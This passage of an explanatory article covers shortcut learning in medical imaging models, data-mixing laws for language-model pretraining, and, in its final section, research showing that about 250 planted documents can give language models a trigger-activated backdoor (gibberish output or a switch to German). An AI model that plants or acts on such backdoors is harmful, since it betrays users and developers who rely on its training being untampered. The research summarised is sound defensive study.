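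Pooling did not clearly make the network worse at Indiana, where it scored highest of the three. With only 39 pneumonia cases there, the differences may be due to chance. Pooling more clearly distorted the internal test, which made the network look far better than it was.

### How the hospital gave the answer away

To use the hospital as a clue, a network has to recognise it. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do only that, and it identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Cropping out the token would probably not have helped much, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or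 file compression can leave traces throughout an image.

The network can then lower its log loss by taking the hospital into account. Suppose a faint shadow on the lung is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in other patients. At Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with this shadow has a 61% chance of having pneumonia. At the NIH, where the rate is 1.2%, the chance is 3.5%. Each probability is correct for its hospital, so a network that ignored the hospital would have a higher loss on the pooled data.

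The network has no valid base rate of pneumonia for a third hospital. An Indiana image whose contrast happens to resemble Mount Sinai's may get a score suited to a ward of very sick patients. If the scores of all Indiana images rose by the same amount, the ranking of patients would not change and only the threshold would be wrong. The ranking gets worse when the increase varies between images for reasons unrelated to disease, or when the network has learned less about lungs because it could already predict so much from the hospital.

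Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't the one its developers intended it to use. It can happen even when all the training data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of patients with portable X-rays on the inpatient wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department, and a network could identify the department correctly for every test image. The researchers discovered afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency images were stored with inverted colours.

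Some shortcuts would pass a test at an outside hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. That may work at every hospital where treated patients get X-rays, but it fails for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### Changing the balance of disease

The hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the first comparison could not isolate the cause. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, with half the patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

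| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference in rates grew, in either direction, its score at the training hospitals rose and its score at Indiana fell.

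The gap between the two scores is well established for all four unbalanced sets. It is less certain how much accuracy the model would have lost on Indiana's patients, because the 95% confidence intervals for the best and worst Indiana results (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

Balancing the pneumonia rates between hospitals stops a model from improving its predictions by recognising the hospital. But it means discarding most of the images, and it only deals with differences that someone has thought to balance. It would have missed the difference between the scanners in Mount Sinai's two departments.

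### Recent tests at outside hospitals

Eight years after the 2018 networks, imaging models still often lose accuracy at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six models with both internal and external tests, and all six did somewhat worse on outside data. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, the average AUC for predicting malignancy fell by 0.12. Many developers don't test on outside data at all. According to *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the studies it covers included an external validation.

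The most serious failures may also not show up in average AUC. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. One network was the same type Zech and colleagues had used. On the eight findings the datasets shared, its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. In Hanoi it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

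The alarm thresholds did much worse. At the NIH, the network flagged 42% of the images with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). At Stanford, with the same threshold, it flagged about one out of 121. A hospital that installed the model as delivered would have missed nearly every case. The network still ranked the Stanford images well, with an AUC above 0.82, so a threshold chosen with local data could have restored much of its usefulness.

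Developers often offer heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, as a safeguard against such errors. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether answers were more likely to be correct when the heatmap focused on the chest. Adding this measure to the model's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011 in AUC, and in Hanoi it made detection slightly worse for one of the networks.

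Commercial products have larger training sets. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one product, trained on more than 300,000 X-rays, at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, using the manufacturer's threshold. Among 940 patients, it found 90% of collapsed lungs and 84% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs), but only 64% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates. These results are much better than the near-total failure on oedema at Stanford. The study had no matching internal test, so we can't tell how much accuracy the product lost when it moved to these hospitals. The patients were also a selected group, since all had needed a CT scan. The main analysis counted only abnormalities that radiologists judged visible on the X-ray.

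### Whether more hospitals remove the shortcut

Adding hospitals to a dataset helps if it breaks the link between hospital and disease. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour samples, draws on more than 140 institutions but still has this link. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that can recognise the site code from an image can therefore infer the cancer type.

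Pathologists now use *foundation models*, which developers pretrain on large collections of tissue images and then adapt to many tasks. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, tested 20 of them on images from 34 medical centres. For most image patches, the hospital could be identified from any of the 20 models' internal representations. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, published by analytica-world, describes a model that called a clearly malignant sample healthy because the hospital it came from had sent almost nothing but healthy samples, whereas the pneumonia detector had associated Mount Sinai with disease.

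*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports from the same tests that models trained on more data tended to be more robust to hospital differences (a correlation of 0.69), though none was fully robust. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that the variety of the data may matter more than its volume.

A model can represent the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis, so a more telling test is to vary how closely hospital and diagnosis are correlated, as Zech and colleagues did. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) describes such a test on pathology models, in which most combinations of model and method got substantially worse as hospital and label became more closely correlated. However, two models pretrained on images together with text, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on breast cancer slides.

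The largest test of pooled training for chest X-rays is *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained 1,800 models on four pooled datasets to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, then tested them on a fifth. Overall, models that were more accurate on data from the four training datasets were also more accurate on the fifth (a correlation of 0.86). The researchers then used an algorithm to search the fifth dataset for images on which this pattern reversed, and found a set of 55,000, about three quarters of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

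The algorithm selected images for this pattern, so the result calls for some caution. But the reversal also appeared in models that the algorithm had not used to choose the images. It didn't appear in random subsets or in the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images are not just the hard ones. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model" for up to 75% of new data. The correlation supports a slightly weaker claim, that models that scored higher internally tended to do worse on the selected images. It doesn't show how much worse they did or identify the shortcut responsible.

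### Coverage and transfer in general-purpose models

General-purpose models train on far more varied data than any medical classifier. One explanation of their success is *coverage*, meaning that with enough data, most new inputs are close to something the model has already seen. Another is *transfer*, meaning that the model learns abstractions that also work on inputs unlike its training examples. If coverage explains most of their success, a model of any size may still fail at a hospital with unfamiliar scanners.

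Researchers have tested this most directly on CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions from the web. CLIP recognises objects in sketches much better than older networks trained on photographs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that its accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar image in the training data and up to 69% on sketches with a near copy. They then retrained the model without the 8.3 million images, out of about 200 million, that were closer to the test sketches than anything in ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs. Accuracy on sketches fell from 50% to 45%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on photographs, would have reached about 14%, so near copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

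This was weaker evidence for transfer than it first appeared, because some of the same researchers noticed that the reduced training set still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images. The closest matches to a test sketch of a dog had been removed, but the model could still learn from other sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained CLIP on 57 million images that were almost all photographs. It recognised 18% of objects in drawings and paintings, compared with 40% for a model trained on an equally large random sample of the web images. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and paintings raised its score on those styles to 41% and lowered its score on photographs by less than one point.

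*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on some image styles helps a model recognise objects in another. A model trained almost only on photographs recognised 19.5% of the test sketches. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but nothing from the sketch collection, raised this to 30.1%. Also adding sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%. The other styles therefore closed a little over 40% of the gap between training without sketches and training with them. They hardly helped with very crude line drawings.

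These experiments can identify causes because the researchers retrained the model with and without a given kind of image. But the models are small by current standards, and a result about naming objects in sketches may not hold for systems that reason at length. However, Luo, Yang and colleagues (*What Remains OOD?*, 2026) tested 37 image-text models on unusual concepts and found that newer models did not always do better.

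The strongest evidence for transfer comes from mathematics. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, was proved with AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most as solved within six months, amid a wave of AI results. Models can't have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them before. Someone who favours coverage can reply that the definitions, partial results and techniques were all in the training data, and they probably were. But most people would call it transfer to combine known pieces into a solution that had eluded every expert, so it is no longer tenable to say that these models merely match stored examples.

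We can't tell from the proofs how far a model can go beyond its training data, because nobody has retrained a leading model without, say, number theory to see what it could still prove. The proofs are also weak evidence of how often a model is right on a new input, since mathematicians can check them and discard the failed attempts. A radiology department often has no quick way to tell that an answer is wrong. Checking a proof also catches shortcuts that make it invalid, whereas recognising Mount Sinai's scanners improved the pneumonia network's score.

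A model capable of transfer can still learn this kind of shortcut. Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the varied training set and tested the model on sketches of other objects. Accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than the 30.1% with no sketches. They suspected that the model had learned to associate the sketch style with the objects it had seen sketched, much as the pneumonia network associated Mount Sinai's images with disease. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of objects that were not possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

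## Setting the proportions of text that a language model is trained on

A language model's developer must divide a fixed number of training tokens among web pages, code, books, mathematics, scientific papers and dozens of languages. Most of the tokens usually come from web text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, report that over 95% of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, came from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia.

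Developers choose these proportions because they cannot sample the requests that a future chatbot will get. Logs from an earlier chatbot would be poor training text because people mostly ask about things they don't know, so their questions contain few of the answers.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2026) show in *Shift is Good* that even when a developer knows the future mix of questions, training on a different mix can improve performance in many settings, including when the subjects are unrelated. Suppose 90% of questions will be about law and 10% about chemistry, and the error on each subject is 1 divided by its share of the training text. With matching shares, the average error is 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2. With shares of 75% and 25%, it is 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6. The extra chemistry text greatly reduces the error on chemistry, while the error on law rises only slightly because the model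 still has plenty of law text.

### Simple rules for dividing the budget

*Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), describes the rules that developers use to set proportions without running experiments. Proportional sampling gives each source a share proportional to its size, and uniform sampling gives every source the same share. Developers also upsample sources they consider good, such as encyclopedias.

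For languages, a common compromise is *temperature sampling*, which raises each language's natural share to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the shares stay the same, and as T grows they approach equality. The multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 used T = 3.33. If one language had 99% of the text and another 1%, this setting would give the smaller one a share of about 20%. Each document in the smaller language would then appear in training about 25 times as often as a document in the larger one.

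*DoReMi* (2023) was an early attempt to replace such rules with a calculation. It used a small model to set the proportions for one 30 times as large. The paper reports that the large model then trained 2.6 times as fast on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources.

### Predicting the loss from the shares

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts what a change in the shares will do. They began with two sources from the Pile, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages, and trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of them. They then measured the loss on held-out text from each source. Once they had subtracted a constant, the logarithm of the loss fell in a straight line as the source's share rose. Their law for any number of sources is

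L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(t_i1 × r_1 + t_i2 × r_2 + … + t_iM × r_M)

L_i is the loss on held-out text of kind i, and r_1 to r_M are the shares of the M training sources. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture can remove, and k_i sets the size of the rest. Each t_ij measures how text from source j affects the loss on kind i, where negative values lower the loss and positive values raise it. The shares add up to 1, so only the differences between the t's affect the prediction. Researchers find c, k and t by fitting the formula to the results of training runs that all use the same model size and amount of training.

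Suppose t_ii is −4 and the other t's are zero. Each increase of ten percentage points in source i's share of the training data then multiplies the removable part of the loss by e^(−0.4), or about 0.67, which removes about a third of what is left.

Ye and colleagues fitted the law to 24 mixtures of three sources and used it to predict the losses of eight others. The average error was below 0.01 on books and web pages and 0.037 on code, where always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given an error of 0.88. Most kinds of text in the Pile hardly affected each other, but dialogue made the models better at web text, and symbolic text such as code made them worse at prose. The mixture formula describes a predictor with unlimited capacity, so it cannot account for harm between sources that have no inputs in common.

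*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) attributes the interaction between sources to the model's limited capacity. In this account, all sources draw on the same basic skills, such as grammar and arithmetic, but each also has many rarer skills. A model can't learn all of these, so raising one source's share makes its rare skills more valuable in training, and they displace those of other sources. Harder sources also need more examples, which shifts the best mixture towards them. Formulas built on these two effects fitted the measured losses better than earlier laws did, with fewer adjustable numbers. That supports the explanation, although other mechanisms might produce similar curves.

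### From small runs to large ones

Fitting such a mixing law directly to a large model would mean training the model dozens of times. Ye and colleagues instead trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures, for 30 billion tokens each. For every mixture, they fitted a curve to the loss during training and extended it to a longer run, then used the same method to extrapolate to larger models. They fitted the mixing law to these extrapolated losses and searched for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss.

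They tested the new proportions on a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. It matched the final loss of a model trained on the default mixture in 73% of the training steps. They estimated that a model trained on the default mixture would need 48% more steps to match the new model's final loss.

The law still has to be refitted for each model size and amount of data. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, include both in one formula:

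L = E + 1 / (C_1 × h_1^γ_1 + … + C_k × h_k^γ_k) + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on a chosen target text, h_1 to h_k are the shares of the k sources, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is a constant that does not depend on the mixture or the scale. C_i measures how useful source i is for the target, and γ_i controls how the benefit grows with its share. The last two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. α and β set how fast they shrink, and A and B determine their size.

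In this version, the shares and the scale are in separate terms, so the best mixture is the same for small and large models. In a second version, A and B depend on the shares, so the best mixture changes with scale.

Shukor and colleagues fitted both versions to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, then used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The simpler version had an average error of 0.31% on C4, a collection of web text, and 4.45% on Wikipedia. The second version reduced the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but was less accurate than the simpler one on five of the seven sources.

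Together, the small runs used about four times as much computation as the one 7-billion-parameter run in the test. But Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 runs are enough to fit the law, and commercial models train for far longer than their test model did, so small runs can save a lot of computation in practice.

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) traced the inconsistent results of earlier methods to inaccurate parameter values in the mixing laws that each method assumes.

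### When scarce text repeats

The laws of Ye and Shukor assume an endless supply of new text from every source. Good text is often scarce, and a developer who wants to give it a large share has to repeat it:

repetitions = total training tokens × share / tokens in the source

If a small dataset makes up a fixed share of the training text, a longer run repeats it more times. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can distort the results of a small trial. They mixed WikiText, 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles, with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and scored the models on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, or nearly five passes through the articles.

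In a trial a sixteenth as long as the full run, a share of 15% covers less than a third of the articles once. The share that did best in the trial was 100%, which meant only two passes through the articles. A developer who used that share in the full run would have been 85 percentage points above the best share and repeated the same articles 32 times.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the trial. If the trial uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of the articles, each article is repeated as many times as in the full run. This cut the error from 85 points to 10 with WikiText as the scarce source, and from 70 points to 15 with medical abstracts from PubMed.

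The method failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, where the error was 55 points with the correction and 25 without. That model did best with about 24 repetitions in the full run, and a sixteenth of the articles gave it too few different ones to learn from. For the largest model, extrapolating from two uncorrected trials, the second about twice as long as the first, also worked well and reduced the error to 9 points. The two trials used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for the single corrected trial.

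Small errors in predicted loss matter because good and bad mixtures can have similar losses. In a test with three sources and a model of 757 million parameters, the best mixture had a loss of 2.770, and the one Zhou and colleagues predicted from a single corrected trial had a loss of 2.852. This 3% difference is smaller than the error of Shukor and colleagues' simpler law on Wikipedia. A law with an error that large can still rank mixtures correctly if it is off by a similar amount on all of them.

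Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied how many times scarce training text can usefully be repeated. They trained language models more than 2,000 times, mixing scarce text, such as German or mathematics, with plentiful English. The best number of repetitions for the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20. A common rule of thumb is a limit of about four, but it comes from experiments that repeated the entire dataset. In a mixture, the plentiful source keeps supplying fresh text, which delays overfitting.

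This is higher than the five repetitions that were best for Zhou and colleagues' largest model, probably because that model trained on only about 3 tokens per parameter, compared with about 100 for Sedova and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' smallest model, which trained on roughly 125 tokens per parameter, did best with 24 repetitions, which fits this explanation.

Sedova and colleagues' law discounts repeated text. In it, r passes through a source are worth as much as

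1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

passes' worth of new text, where r₁ is a fitted number. If r₁ were 10, then 20 passes would be worth about 9.5, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11.

To compare laws, they counted the training tokens that a developer would waste by using the mixture a law recommended instead of the best mixture in hindsight. The median waste was 26% with their law and 88% with a version of Shukor and colleagues' law, which treats repeated text as new.

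A developer can also avoid repetition by accepting lower-quality text. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with an automatic quality score. After 30 billion tokens of training, models that drew on pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles reached a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for models that kept repeating the top 1%. The best filter therefore depends on the length of training, and a longer run may justify including lower-quality pages.

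### Optimal for which text?

All of these methods search for the mixture with the lowest loss on some held-out text, and someone has to choose that text. If it consists of K known kinds, Ye and colleagues minimise

s_1 × L_1 + … + s_K × L_K

where s_i is the fraction of the target text that is of kind i. The training shares r are the result of the calculation, but the target shares s are an input to it. In the example of law and chemistry, the best training shares were 75% and 25% because 90% of the target questions were about law. A developer who gave the two subjects equal weight in the target would get 50% and 50% from the same text and the same error curves.

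Shukor and colleagues calculated one mixture of SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources, to minimise the average loss over those sources, and another to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset that developers use to train assistants. They then trained a model of 7 billion parameters on each mixture, and two more models for comparison.

| How the shares were set | CORE (median of a set of tasks) | MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | BoolQ (yes-no questions) |
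|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on OpenHermes | 58 | 37 | 67 |
| Lowest average loss on the seven sources | 56 | 32 | 60 |
| Equal shares | 53 | 30 | 46 |
| SlimPajama's own proportions | 52 | 25 | 51 |

Each of the two calculated mixtures gave the lowest loss on its own target. The one for OpenHermes also gave the best scores in the table, probably because OpenHermes resembles test questions more than a random sample of the web does. On six other benchmarks, the four models were within 3 points of each other. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model trained on SlimPajama's own proportions did no better than guessing, although it had as many parameters and training tokens as the others.

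*Chameleon* (2025) gives another example of the trade-off by comparing two models trained on SlimPajama, one using proportions from its own method and the other using proportions that Ye and colleagues had tuned to the Pile. The second model predicted scientific papers and code better, but books and web pages worse. The methods also differ in other ways, so the choice of target may explain only part of the difference.

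Readers cannot infer a developer's target from the published proportions of a model's training data. Zhou and colleagues scored their models only on Wikipedia articles, yet the best mixture for the largest model was 85% web pages, because the articles ran out. Someone who saw only the proportions might conclude that the developer cared mostly about the web.

The target set thus stands in for future inputs, which nobody can sample. Ye and colleagues suggest that it could consist of questions from real users, and their method can handle a target whose composition is unknown. But those questions would come from users of an earlier product, and people whose language or field that product handled badly would have had little reason to keep asking. The new mixture could therefore underrepresent those languages and fields too.

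### Shares too small to have any effect

Gu and colleagues found that models can learn almost nothing from a source until its share of the training data crosses a threshold. This conflicts with the mixing laws, which are smooth and so imply that a little more of a useful source always lowers the loss a little.

Gu and colleagues invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They wrote these facts in varying sentences and mixed the biographies with educational web pages. Because the facts were random, a model could know them only by memorising them. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether it completed the sentence exactly.

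Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, including text from 320,000 biographies. When biographies made up 25% or less of the training text, the model learned almost none of them, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy at 30% and about 80% accuracy at 40%. Its threshold, the share of biographies it needed before it began to learn them, was probably high for a larger model because it had four times as many to learn. When models of different sizes were given the same 320,000 biographies, the larger ones could learn them at smaller shares. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had thresholds.

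To test whether the smaller model needed to see each biography more often, Gu and colleagues trained it 16 times as long with biographies making up 20% of the training data. It saw each biography about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. The training time needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the biographies' share when that share was above 40%, but rose much faster as the share fell below 40%.

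They compare the model's capacity to a knapsack that training fills with whatever lowers the average loss most. All the biographies appear equally often, so storing any of their facts lowers the loss by the same amount per unit of capacity. Capacity used for web text has diminishing returns, because the first units go to common words and grammar and later ones to increasingly rare details.

Suppose a model has filled its capacity with web text, and the last unit of capacity lowers the loss by 4 times web text's share of the data. Using that unit for biographies instead would lower the loss by 10 times their share. When biographies make up 25% of the data, the unit lowers the loss by 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 if used for web text and 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 if used for biographies, so the best model stores no biographies. At 30%, the values are 2.8 and 3.0, so moving capacity to biographies lowers the loss.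 Storing any one biography helps as much as storing any other, so a small increase in their share can take the model from storing almost none of them to storing a great many. Training for longer at the same share changes neither value.

A larger model has already learned more from the web text, so its last unit of capacity is worth less and the threshold is lower. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as A × M^(−α), one more unit is worth α × A × M^(−α−1). Setting this equal to the value of storing a fact gives the fraction of the training data that the fact must make up before the model learns it:

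threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283 on the web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. In an experiment with 10,000 biographies of unequal frequency, the exponent was 1.152. With that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues also tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on facts from Wikidata, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often each fact appears in the training data. Larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects.

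The threshold applies to each fact, wherever it appears. The models may therefore still have learned from Wikipedia despite its tiny share of OLMo 2's data, since many of the same facts are elsewhere on the web. Real sources also mix common facts with rare ones, which makes the jump less sharp for the source as a whole.

Removing some of a scarce kind of text can help a model learn from the rest, because each remaining document appears more often if that kind of text keeps the same share of the training data. Keeping 56% of a set of 1.28 million biographies raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. Adding shorter statements of the same facts can also help. Gu and colleagues added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies. When these entries came to 30% of the length of the original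 text, the model learned 20 times as many facts, although the total share of biographical text stayed at 10%.

A model may therefore learn a particular fact better from many short statements of it than from a few long articles. Some planted behaviours, however, depend on the number of documents used to plant them rather than on those documents' share of the training data.

Thresholds are a second reason small trials can mislead. A source may greatly improve a model with 7 billion parameters without improving one with 70 million, so a developer who tested it only on the small model might drop it.

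### Proportions that nobody sets

Developers choose how much of the training data comes from each source, but they rarely control how often the text mentions one country compared with another. China appears 441 million times in OLMo 2's pretraining data, and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how such imbalances affect a model's answers to questions like whether France or Brazil is larger.

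Researchers trained language models of 163 million parameters on natural text plus a small amount of synthetic text that correctly answered questions about which of two countries is larger. At many points during training, they fitted a statistical model to the answers to see what best predicted them. At first, the language models tended to choose the country they had seen more often, which works better than chance because larger countries tend to get more mentions. Later, they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question. Finally, they chose according to actual size.

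The share of synthetic text determined how far the models got.

| Share of synthetic text | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | The models never learned to compare sizes and kept choosing by position |
| 0.1% | Correct comparison emerged after about 2,500 training steps |
| 1% | Correct comparison emerged within 1,000 steps, with no phase of choosing by position |

This resembles the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, at a much lower share. Every run used the same total amount of training, so the number of synthetic examples rose with their share, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

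None of these shares affected the early preference for frequently mentioned countries. To reduce it, Chan and colleagues selected natural text that mentioned all countries about equally often. The preference became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also evened out how often countries appeared in the synthetic text. Correct comparison emerged earliest in that case. Selecting text this way also changes its subject matter, for instance by removing articles about American politics, so the more even frequencies may not be the only cause.

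They then examined saved versions of the OLMo 2 models, which had trained on natural text without the synthetic examples. When asked which country is larger, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose by position throughout training. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare sizes after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

The largest model was also tested on 18 types of question about countries, American states, universities, films and people. In its earliest saved version, frequency was the best predictor of the answers on 15 of them. These included eight of the nine types that ask for the smaller item, where the more famous name is usually wrong, so the preference is unlikely to have been an early form of knowledge about size.

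Only the experiments with small models show that the data caused these phases, because nobody retrained the 32-billion-parameter model on more balanced text. The small models' preference for familiar names weakened, but late in training they were still more accurate when the right answer was the name they had seen more often.

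## When 250 documents change a language model

Gu and colleagues found that a small model learned almost nothing from a set of biographies, even when they made up a fifth of its training text. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions reported a seemingly opposite result. They found that 250 documents changed how a model behaved, although they supplied only about one in 600,000 of its training tokens.

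Security researchers call it *data poisoning* when someone puts text into a training set to change a model's behaviour. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only after a certain phrase or other cue. Earlier work measured planted text as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used datasets of 100 billion tokens and planted shares of up to 0.1%. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion. If an attack's success depended on this share, larger models would be safer, because they are trained on more text and an outsider would have to plant more of it.

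### Number of documents or share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. They used four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and they trained every combination three times.

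The researchers tested whether the models would produce gibberish after one rare phrase. Each model continued 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase at the end, and the researchers compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is high for random text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse. The last column of this table gives approximate values from Anthropic's published plots.

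| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

With 250 documents, models of every size learned the response and still wrote normally without the phrase. The smallest model learned it last, but with 500 documents the differences between sizes almost disappeared. With 100 documents, no model learned it reliably. The two largest models began to respond after seeing about 100 to 125 planted documents, so 100 may have been just below the number needed.

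Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset their extra ordinary text, so comparing model sizes alone can't show that the planted share is irrelevant. Better evidence comes from the two smaller sizes, which began to respond after about the same number of planted documents whether they were trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a published model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

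Fine-tuning gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch languages in more than 80% of tests, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a formula to the success rate:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

Here n is the size of the dataset and b is the number of planted examples. Under this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only three or four more planted examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit their results about as well.

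The number of planted examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When researchers raised the learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters larger, it took about 20 examples instead of 90 to change GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour.

### How this fits with the threshold for facts

The two results can both hold. The explanation that follows is an inference from them, not something that either group has tested.

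Part of the conflict comes from the units. In Gu and colleagues' measurements, the frequency at which a fact must appear before a model learns it falls with model size M as 1/M^1.152. Souly and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text. The number of times a fact must appear is the required frequency multiplied by the size of the dataset, so

appearances needed ∝ M / M^1.152 = 1 / M^0.152

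As models grow from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the share needed falls by a factor of about 35, but the number of appearances needed falls by only about 37%. So if datasets grow with model size, even ordinary facts should need to appear a nearly constant number of times.

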